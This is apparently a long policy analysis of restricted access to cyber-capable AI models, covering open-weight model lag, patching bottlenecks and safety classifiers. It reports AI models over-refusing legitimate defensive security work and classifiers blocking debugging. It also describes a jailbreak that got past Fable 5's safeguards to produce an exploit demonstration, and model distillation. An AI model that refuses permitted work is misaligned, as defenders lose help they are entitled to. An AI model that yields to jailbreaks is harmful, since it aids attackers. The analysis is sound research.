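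Slower repairs increase the saving. With s = 0.6 and A = 4, lowering r to 0.1 raises it from 1.52 to 1.98 months, because slow defenders have more open flaws that the restriction keeps attackers from exploiting. But the restriction then removes only a third of the selected defenders' exposure, compared with 63% at the faster rate.

The biggest omission is that excluded defenders can still use weaker tools. The hospital engineer can scan code with a public model from the first day. If public models let such defenders repair half their flaws before attackers catch up, the added exposure at least halves. The case with s = 0.3 and A = 4 then turns into a slight benefit, 0.76 against 0.70 at most. However, attackers have the public models too, and restricting a stronger model doesn't hide flaws that a public one can already find, so part of the benefit of restriction disappears as well.

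The example also ignores how attackers catch up. If somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model, excluded defenders can download it the same day as the attackers. L then shrinks to A, and the added exposure falls to zero for anyone able to run the model. If attackers steal access or build their own model in secret, excluded defenders gain no access. A restriction does less harm to the defenders it leaves out when open-weight models are better, yet advocates of general release rely heavily on the claim that attackers already have good ones.

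Some did use open-weight models in this way. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack on its systems. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. His objection applies to any hospital that would need months to deploy a downloaded model.

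Finally, the example treats all attackers as one group and all flaws as equally harmful. Like the earlier calculation, it also assumes that users install patches immediately.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Attackers may match a restricted model at one task long before they match it at another, so A has no single value. Aisle, the start-up whose results the R Street Institute cited, showed that A was close to zero for one task. Its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, had published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

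One 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, gave an attacker complete control of any machine running its file-sharing service. The faulty function copies data from a network message into a small area of memory without checking that it fits. Aisle gave eight models only this function, told them that the data and its stated length came from the network, and asked them to look for security flaws. Each model got a single request and no tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge.

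A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another free operating system, was harder to identify. Finding it requires recognising that very large numbers can wrap round and pass two checks that no number should be able to pass together. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Others missed most of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classed the code as robust. Fort acknowledged that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound.

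A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Aisle repeated his check with more models, six of which completed three runs on each version. These six found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

False alarms matter little when someone hands the model one suspicious function, but they make it very hard to search a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a flaw. A model that flags all 10, along with two-thirds of the sound functions, produces 6,670 warnings, and only one in 667 is real. Most sound code looks less suspicious than a function somebody has just repaired, so the false-alarm rate in practice should be much lower. But even at 1%, someone would have to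 sort 10 real flaws from about 100 false alarms. In a forum discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter compared Aisle's task to telling a needle from a single straw, which is easier than finding a needle in a haystack.

Someone searching a whole program also has to work out the facts that Aisle gave the models in advance. A copying step is harmless if another part of the program has already checked the length of the data. Mythos Preview had to trace the data back to the network through other code to learn that nothing had checked its length.

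Fort replies that software built around a model can do much of this work by picking out promising functions, passing them to the model, and testing its answers. He points out that Anthropic also had its model rank files and confirm flaws by making programs crash, and he argues that cheap models can make up for weaker reasoning by looking everywhere. Aisle sells such a system, so it has a commercial reason to play down the model's importance. It also has a record to support the claim, including 15 flaws found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. *System Over Model*, a follow-up from Aisle, tested the company's scanning pipeline with six models to see whether it could flag known flaws without flagging repaired ones. It reported that some small open-weight models were surprisingly good at this.

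The models did less well at exploits. The attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview got around this by splitting the attack across 15 messages. When Aisle described the problem to the other models, none thought of this, though several proposed other solutions, which Aisle did not test. Fort himself sees this kind of invention as the real difference between Mythos and the other models.

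A skilled attacker who could already pick out suspicious code therefore had useful help in April without access to Mythos. An attacker who needed a model to search a large program on its own and then build the exploit had to wait longer, but Aisle's test does not measure how much longer.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on harder tasks. AISI compares each leading open-weight model with a closed model that gets similar results and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks such as analysing compiled code or attacking a web application. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far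 as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI regards the network result as the weaker of the two because it tested fewer networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model, so an attacker could make nearly two attempts with GLM-5.2 for the price of one with Claude.

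Spending more on tokens can partly make up for a weaker model. The Decoder reported on tests by Lyptus Research, which measures models by how long the hardest hacking tasks they can manage would take a person. GPT-5.3-Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. Lyptus put open-weight models 5.7 months behind closed models, which had been doubling the length of the tasks they could do every 5.7 months. An open-weight model could therefore manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could, and a rich attacker might close that gap by spending more.

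Other estimates fall in or near the same range. Ee and Kraprayoon cited a lag of about eight months, based on past trends. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of about four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. In October, Epoch's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry measured a longer lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks alone, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A developer that used the four-month figure to time a restriction on hacking skills might lift it two or three months too early.

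Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August was January or February, when Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview. By Epoch's index, then, Lambert was premature when he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level.

He was right on the CyberGym benchmark. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just above the 83.1% that the R Street Institute cited for Mythos Preview. By this measure, an open-weight developer passed Mythos Preview in about four months, and anyone could download the model two weeks later. But all eight models in Z.ai's table scored between 77% and 85%, so CyberGym no longer separates the best models from the others.

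Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models in tests of exploit building. ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, and the two best closed models in Z.ai's table scored 78.0% and 76.5%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks, GLM-5.3 built 130 exploits within a six-hour limit, against 293 for the leading closed model. Z.ai had a strong incentive to present its model favourably, so these unfavourable results are more believable than the CyberGym score.

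Government testers had found the same pattern with earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In July, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but fell far short of the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or attacks.

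The gap in exploits can close quickly, though. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and solved 39 ExploitGym tasks in six hours. In about two months, further training of the same base model produced GLM-5.3, which more than doubled that score and solved more than three times as many tasks. Z.ai attributes all the improvement to the further training and says the skill developed faster than it expected. Toner had worried about a sudden advance of this kind.

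An attacker also doesn't need the best model if a weaker one can do the job. Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already visible in the browser's public source code but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert wrote that with one of them, a website could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it, though a criminal would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit it. Mythos Preview had turned eight Firefox patches into exploits in the earlier experiment by Anthropic's researchers. The two experiments differed too much to rank the models, but by late October the technique no longer required a restricted model.

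Attacks with open-weight models can also be cheaper. In a November test by the company Vals, an open-weight DeepSeek model came close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian account. An attacker who can try ten companies for the price of one may accept a lower success rate.

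### What the lag implies for a restriction

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and four to seven months after that is early August to early November. The company had expected its advantage to last 6 to 12 months, which was probably somewhat optimistic. On 6 October, six months after the Mythos Preview announcement, it announced that verified individuals could apply for a Mythos model with looser safeguards, so L = 6 is a fair approximation for them.

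In the invented example, if selected defenders look after 60% of the flaws, the break-even point is 2.9 months, well below the estimated delay of four to seven months. If they look after 30%, the break-even point is 4.8 months, which is within the range of estimates, so the restriction might help or harm. A longer restriction raises the break-even point. If L were 12 months instead of six, it would be about seven months for the 60% group, at the top of the range. The published estimates therefore support a restriction of about half a year that covers most of the important flaws, but give little support to one that lasts a year.

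Open-weight developers can also lengthen the attackers' delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 during the two weeks that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. In the example with s = 0.6, adding two weeks to A, from 4 to 4.5 months, raises the net benefit of the restriction from 0.72 to 1.02 months of exposure per flaw, because the delay helps selected defenders and spares everyone else half a month of disadvantage. Nobody could extend the delay after Z.ai released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Hugging Face's page for the model later recorded more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

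All these estimates describe how quickly open-weight models matched earlier closed models, and AISI had warned that the pattern might not hold after a large jump in capability. In December it reported another such jump. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network that AISI had hardened with a security firm's help. They succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older, failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no planted attack route, and AISI told the models only what to achieve. They worked out new techniques and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

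The test was easier than a real attack would be. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, one standard Windows protection was disabled, and a configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI had spent five months preparing the test, and an AI solved it the first time it was used.

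If open-weight developers kept taking four to seven months to catch up, one of them would match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, between January and April 2027. They may need longer, because Astra invented techniques that earlier models did not. They may need less time if further training brings out such skills as abruptly as it did in GLM-5.3.

### Stolen access and copied models

Attackers can use a stolen or borrowed account to reach a restricted model instead of waiting for an equally capable unrestricted one. The restriction can then delay them by only a few days, while the defenders it excludes still have no access.

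The invented example gives a rough idea of how likely a leak can be before a restriction increases exposure on average. With s = 0.6, the restriction reduces exposure by a net 0.72 months per flaw if attackers take four months to catch up, and increases it by a net 1.47 months if they take one. On average, it still reduces exposure unless the chance of a leak in the first month exceeds about one in three. This assumes that the leak gives every attacker the model permanently, as stolen weights might. One stolen account that the developer closes within a week would do far less harm.

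The chance of a leak is hard to estimate. For example, the public never learned the details behind the White House's reported concern about Chinese access to Mythos. An intelligence agency that discovers such access may prefer to keep watching, and a company whose account was stolen has little wish to publicize the theft. A low number of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that leaks are rare.

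Competitors can also copy some of a model's skill through distillation, which involves sending the model many requests and training another model to give similar replies. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Axios reported. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation very difficult to stop, since each request can look like ordinary use.

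A model that only a few partners can query is much harder to copy in this way. Releasing a public version with safeguards gives up some of that protection. If hacking skill grows out of general programming skill, as Anthropic believes, a competitor that copied only Fable 5's harmless programming answers might still get a better hacking model. The competitor would learn less about building exploits, because Fable 5 refuses to show how. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. If so, safeguards on public models slow down both criminals who use the models directly and competitors who copy them.

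## How much early access turns into repaired software

Selected defenders have perhaps four to seven months before attackers catch up, so the value of early access depends on how many flaws they repair in that time. To begin a repair, a model flags a possible flaw, someone confirms that it is real, and someone reports it to the code's maintainers. The maintainers then write and release a patch, and the people who run the software install it. In Project Glasswing, the first step went very fast. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the project began, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Progress through the later steps depended largely on whether the people who found a flaw could also change the code.

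### Companies that fix their own code

In its May update, Anthropic gave examples but did not say how many of those flaws the partners had patched or who had judged them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious.

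Vendors' release notes offer a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic. Microsoft fixed around 100 flaws a month in 2025, but more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Google's Chrome 149 patched 429 flaws in June, according to a headline collected in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026). Both companies were founding partners of Glasswing and can clearly repair software on a large scale, but it is harder to tell how much of this repair resulted from early access. The totals include flaws found by any method, and Microsoft's largest releases came in the autumn, when defenders could also use strong models from other developers.

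Customers also used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says companies patched more because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slower process of private disclosure.

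### Flaws reported to open-source maintainers

Anthropic scans open-source projects itself. Six outside security firms check some of the findings before they go to maintainers, and others go out unchecked. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the counts for May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives those for November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
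|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic has no figure for the last step, and warns that users may not have widely installed the patches.

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. If an average of 2,500 were open, the 532 new patches closed about 4% of them a month, compared with the 25% assumed in the previous section's invented example. At 4% a month, about 85% of the flaws would still be open after four months, when attackers might have caught up.

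The true rate is probably higher, because many reports were only weeks old in November, maintainers will decide not to repair some flaws, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. But even at twice the measured rate, nearly three-quarters would still be open after four months. In May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic said that month that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can't yet include the unpatched flaws.

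Many flaws are held up before maintainers hear of them. By November, outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidate flaws, and Anthropic said limited capacity had kept it from reporting many that were already confirmed.

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight from the model to maintainers who ask for them. In a trial of an early version, penetration testers assessed 97 findings the scanner had rated serious. Anthropic said that 85 were fit to report, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong (Help Net Security, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026). The service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

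The scanner removes one bottleneck by having maintainers check the reports. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already sent about 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them. Anthropic later lowered its totals after finding that many reports duplicated its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

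### Checking Anthropic's figures

Nearly all of these counts come from Anthropic alone. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company would not release the details. Anthropic publishes a ledger of individual findings, but it keeps most details secret until the private disclosure period ends.

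The ledger lists fewer fixed flaws than the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421. In November he counted 217, when the dashboard showed 629, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Delay may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic's policy is to wait around 45 days after a patch before publishing details. But that wait should have ended by November for most of the 421 patches counted in September, so delay is unlikely to explain all of it.

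Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a rate of about 0.6%. That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers can't repair flaws nobody has told them about. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, about 4% had a fix by Garrity's count and 12% by Anthropic's. Neither figure covers the code that Glasswing's partners repaired for themselves.

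His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The figures for May show a similar drop. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated as serious, and confirmed 62.4% as both real and serious. Anthropic's claim in November that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

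### Maintainers' experience

Maintainers disagree about how useful the reports are. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports the OpenSSL encryption library, described "appalling" AI reports from 18 months earlier, but found Anthropic's as good as those from people, and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it immediately.

The maintainers of curl, a file transfer tool built into billions of devices, got less from OSS Scanner. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an automated email in November reported 45 vulnerabilities. His team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most repairs took human work, and 11 bugs were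 still open when he wrote. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. He may withdraw from the service if the findings remain so trivial.

These results don't contradict the trial of 97 findings, which covered only flaws the scanner rated serious. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low severity. Other developers have also audited curl unusually thoroughly. When Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl in May, Stenberg still expected projects that had never used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*.

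Even accurate reports can arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. In the spring, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked the company to slow down. In October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for ten days. Hackaday reported that the model produced 948 working exploits that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine, and that the total cost was about $1.2 million. In the same ten days, other contributors patched more than 100 other flaws of the same type. At that pace, patching 948 would take about three months, even if nobody reported anything new.

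Less is known about two old flaws that Anthropic had publicised, one in OpenBSD and one in the video software FFmpeg. According to daily.dev's summary of an article in The Register, neither had a number in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, in the spring. They may still have been repaired by then, since maintainers can fix a flaw without getting it a number.

Maintainers have also learned that different people find the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, has seen researchers independently rediscover flaws that AI tools had already identified. It now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and helped fix well before Anthropic reported it. Such duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they support giving defenders a head start, because they suggest that attackers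 would often find the same flaws.

### From patch to protected machine

Even a small patch can take weeks to reach users. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw that could let an outsider take over some Linux servers without logging in. Kernel developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which supply their own versions of Linux to many organisations, were still preparing theirs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and saw someone scanning the internet, apparently for this flaw.

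Defenders can't rush patches, because a faulty one can stop a working system. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that developers test a patch before releasing it, and that the people who run the system then test it again while keeping their users online. In October the hospital engineer would have received over 1,400 Microsoft fixes at once, bundled together. The engineer would still have needed to check that the bundle didn't disable the patient records system, and to find a time when the wards could do without that system.

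Delays at this last step give attackers time. Plex, which makes a program for streaming films from a home server, patched four flaws in early August. By October attackers were using the flaws to install cryptocurrency miners, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

Attackers exploit very few flaws. By October, the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack included only 26 from Microsoft that year, so Hackaday advised administrators to start with those. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for other flaws. They had exploited one of the 126 published vulnerabilities from Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

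That low number might mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, or that attackers never wanted most of them. A count of patches is therefore a poor measure of protection, because repairing one flaw that criminals are about to use can prevent more harm than repairing hundreds of others. Organisations also have less time to install the patches that matter. The median time between a vulnerability's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, so a hospital that updates its servers every three months would often be too late.

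### Triage, translation and distribution

In June, Ee and Kraprayoon argued that defenders would waste their head start unless somebody organised the work that follows. They compare restricted access to a lockdown, which buys time to make and distribute a vaccine. China's lockdowns kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people took them. As a result, many people died when the lockdowns ended.

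They begin with triage, or deciding whom to help first. They think governments should consider how many people an organisation serves and how long it would take to recover. A well-protected power grid might be running again within hours, whereas a damaged water plant could take days. Governments should also look for software that many sectors share, since one flaw in it can expose all of them.

Translation means turning a model into a tool that a water utility or hospital can safely use. National laboratories could provide digital twins, simulated copies of control systems that let developers test the tool without endangering real equipment. Operators would keep control of critical decisions until the tool had proved reliable.

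Many hospitals, utilities and ports would still lack the staff to install the repaired software, which is the final step. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work inside these organisations, perhaps through a national service programme. Banks and pension funds could contribute, because they would lose money if the software they depend on became unsafe.

Ee and Kraprayoon's main example is UPGRADE, the hospital programme with a budget of more than $40 million. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, runs it with equipment makers, security experts and hospital technology staff, and one team is building a digital twin of an entire hospital. Ee and Kraprayoon cite no results from the programme, so it does not yet show that their proposal works.

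The open-source figures support their diagnosis, but most of the money has gone to other parts of the problem. For Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In March, Anthropic and six other organisations had given $12.5 million to help maintainers sort and repair reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. This comparison somewhat understates the support for repairs, because many partners also use the model to write patches, but the credits don't pay volunteers to review those patches. Anthropic's October announcements did include a programme for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

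### When wider access adds reports instead of repairs

If repair is the bottleneck, giving more people a model that finds flaws can reduce the number of repairs. Suppose a volunteer team has 20 hours a week, and needs one hour to assess a report and three more to repair a real flaw. If it gets five reports a week, all of them real, it can assess and repair all five in that time. If wider access brings in 12 reports, the team spends 12 hours assessing them and has eight left, enough for fewer than three repairs. The team can't safely ignore any of the reports without reading them first.

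This supports narrow access, but only if narrow access keeps the number of reports down. Stenberg thinks others would probably have found curl's 45 problems anyway, because so many people now have capable models and tools.

Better reports would also reduce the work. If each came with a reliable exploit and a tested patch, the team might need 15 minutes to assess it and an hour to finish the repair, so it could deal with all 12 in 15 hours. Curl's experience suggests that most automatically written patches aren't yet good enough for that.

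The bottleneck matters much less to people who can repair what they find. The hospital engineer could find and fix a flaw in a program the hospital wrote without adding to any volunteer's workload. A software company can scan new code and fix flaws before release, so customers don't need to patch them. Defenders can also sometimes switch off the vulnerable part of someone else's code. Linux administrators could do this in October by disabling one type of connection and restarting the affected services while they waited for a patch from Ubuntu or Red Hat. A developer that wants wider access to lead to more repairs would do well to start with people who can change the code or systems they scan, and to send volunteer maintainers help along with the reports.

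## How much legitimate security work the restrictions block

Many people who could repair their own systems, such as the hospital engineer, can use only a public model. How much they get done depends on which requests the model's safeguards block. Anthropic has explained in some detail how it decides what to block for Fable 5, including why it blocks many requests it believes are harmless.

### Where a classifier draws the line

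To train a classifier, Anthropic's staff write rules about what to allow and block, create examples that follow the rules, and train a small model on those examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this process for biology, and the security classifiers are similar. The security classifiers' rules sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic published after Fable 5 came back online in July.

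| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, hiding an attack from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but still block "a large fraction" |
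| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

Every category contains some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, and that high-risk techniques are part of a security professional's daily job. But Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks something outside its intended targets, so any false positive rate it reports will understate how much legitimate work the classifiers block.

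The rule about finding flaws is especially hard to apply. Whether a flaw is high-risk or low-risk depends on whether other models could find it, and nobody can be sure of that before someone has found it. A flaw's category can also change when another developer releases a better model. When the hospital engineer asks whether a page of code has a flaw, the classifier has to estimate how hard the flaw would be to find, without knowing whether there is one.

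### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes and some users try to trick them, so Anthropic sets them to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. It calls these requests the safety margin.

Suppose, hypothetically, that users send 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones. The wide margin therefore blocks 2,500 more harmless requests to stop nine more harmful ones, or about 278 for each additional harmful request stopped. If every wrongly blocked request wastes $10 of somebody's time, users lose about $2,800 for each of those nine. That loss is worth accepting if the harmful request had a one-in-100 chance of leading to a $1 million theft, but not if the thief can get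 the same answer from an open-weight model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for one narrow kind of request. If the classifier's boundary lies well inside harmless territory, a user who gets slightly past it still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic thinks all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

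Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than at any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model available for other uses. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a failure of the safeguards could give the public skills that Anthropic had previously reserved for Glasswing. The alternative was to withhold the model until the classifiers were more precise. The early release benefits people who use Fable 5 for tasks such as writing contracts, but the wide margin mostly hinders security workers.

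### The stricter classifier of 1 July

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led to the June export directive reached only the margin. Amazon's researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic reported that weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

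On 1 July, Anthropic added a stricter classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The company lists debugging as a benign use.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier made Fable 5 less useful to programmers without denying attackers anything they couldn't get from other public models. It probably helped get the model back online, which mattered more to most programmers than some extra interruptions. The extra false positives are then better seen as a drawback of satisfying the government than of stopping attackers.

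Security workers still faced many blocks in October. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even though the models can help with routine security tasks. Cybersecurity is not among the areas Anthropic lists there as having the fewest false positives as of September.

Opus 5.5 is less restrictive, since anyone can use it to scan source code. But according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, searching compiled programs for flaws may trigger a switch to another model, just as exploits and penetration tests do. This is a problem for hospitals that want to check medical devices, because manufacturers usually supply the software without source code.

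On either model, one flagged message can disrupt more than one answer. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the older model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Even then, the classifier may flag the conversation again because the original message is still in it. The API has no automatic fallback unless the customer sets one up, so an unattended program may get no answer.

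### Refusals in a student competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI measured how often three models from 2024 refused to help with real defensive work. They used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The competition allowed all this work, so they treated every refusal as a mistake. They also compared prompts by their wording and subject.

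| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
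| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a prompt if it contained any of 11 words that attackers often use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". But the published rates imply that only about one prompt in 20 contained such a word, and that these prompts produced only about an eighth of refusals, so most refusals must have had some other cause.

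To find out what triggers refusals, Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts a model would refuse. They scored each program by how often it rated a refused prompt as more likely to be refused than an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the prompt's whole meaning scored 0.827. The team concludes that the models react to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests, and defensive prompts often resemble them. For example, a defender who wants to remove a hidden program and an attacker who wants to write one both have to ask how such a program stays hidden.

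The 43.8% for system hardening is surprising, because hardening means changing a system's settings to make it more secure. The way the team detected refusals may partly explain the figure. The team searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't help", but also for "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". The search would therefore count a helpful answer as a refusal if it described a file as potentially malicious or explained that an open connection could be used for an attack. Answers about hardening and malware are especially likely to contain such phrases.

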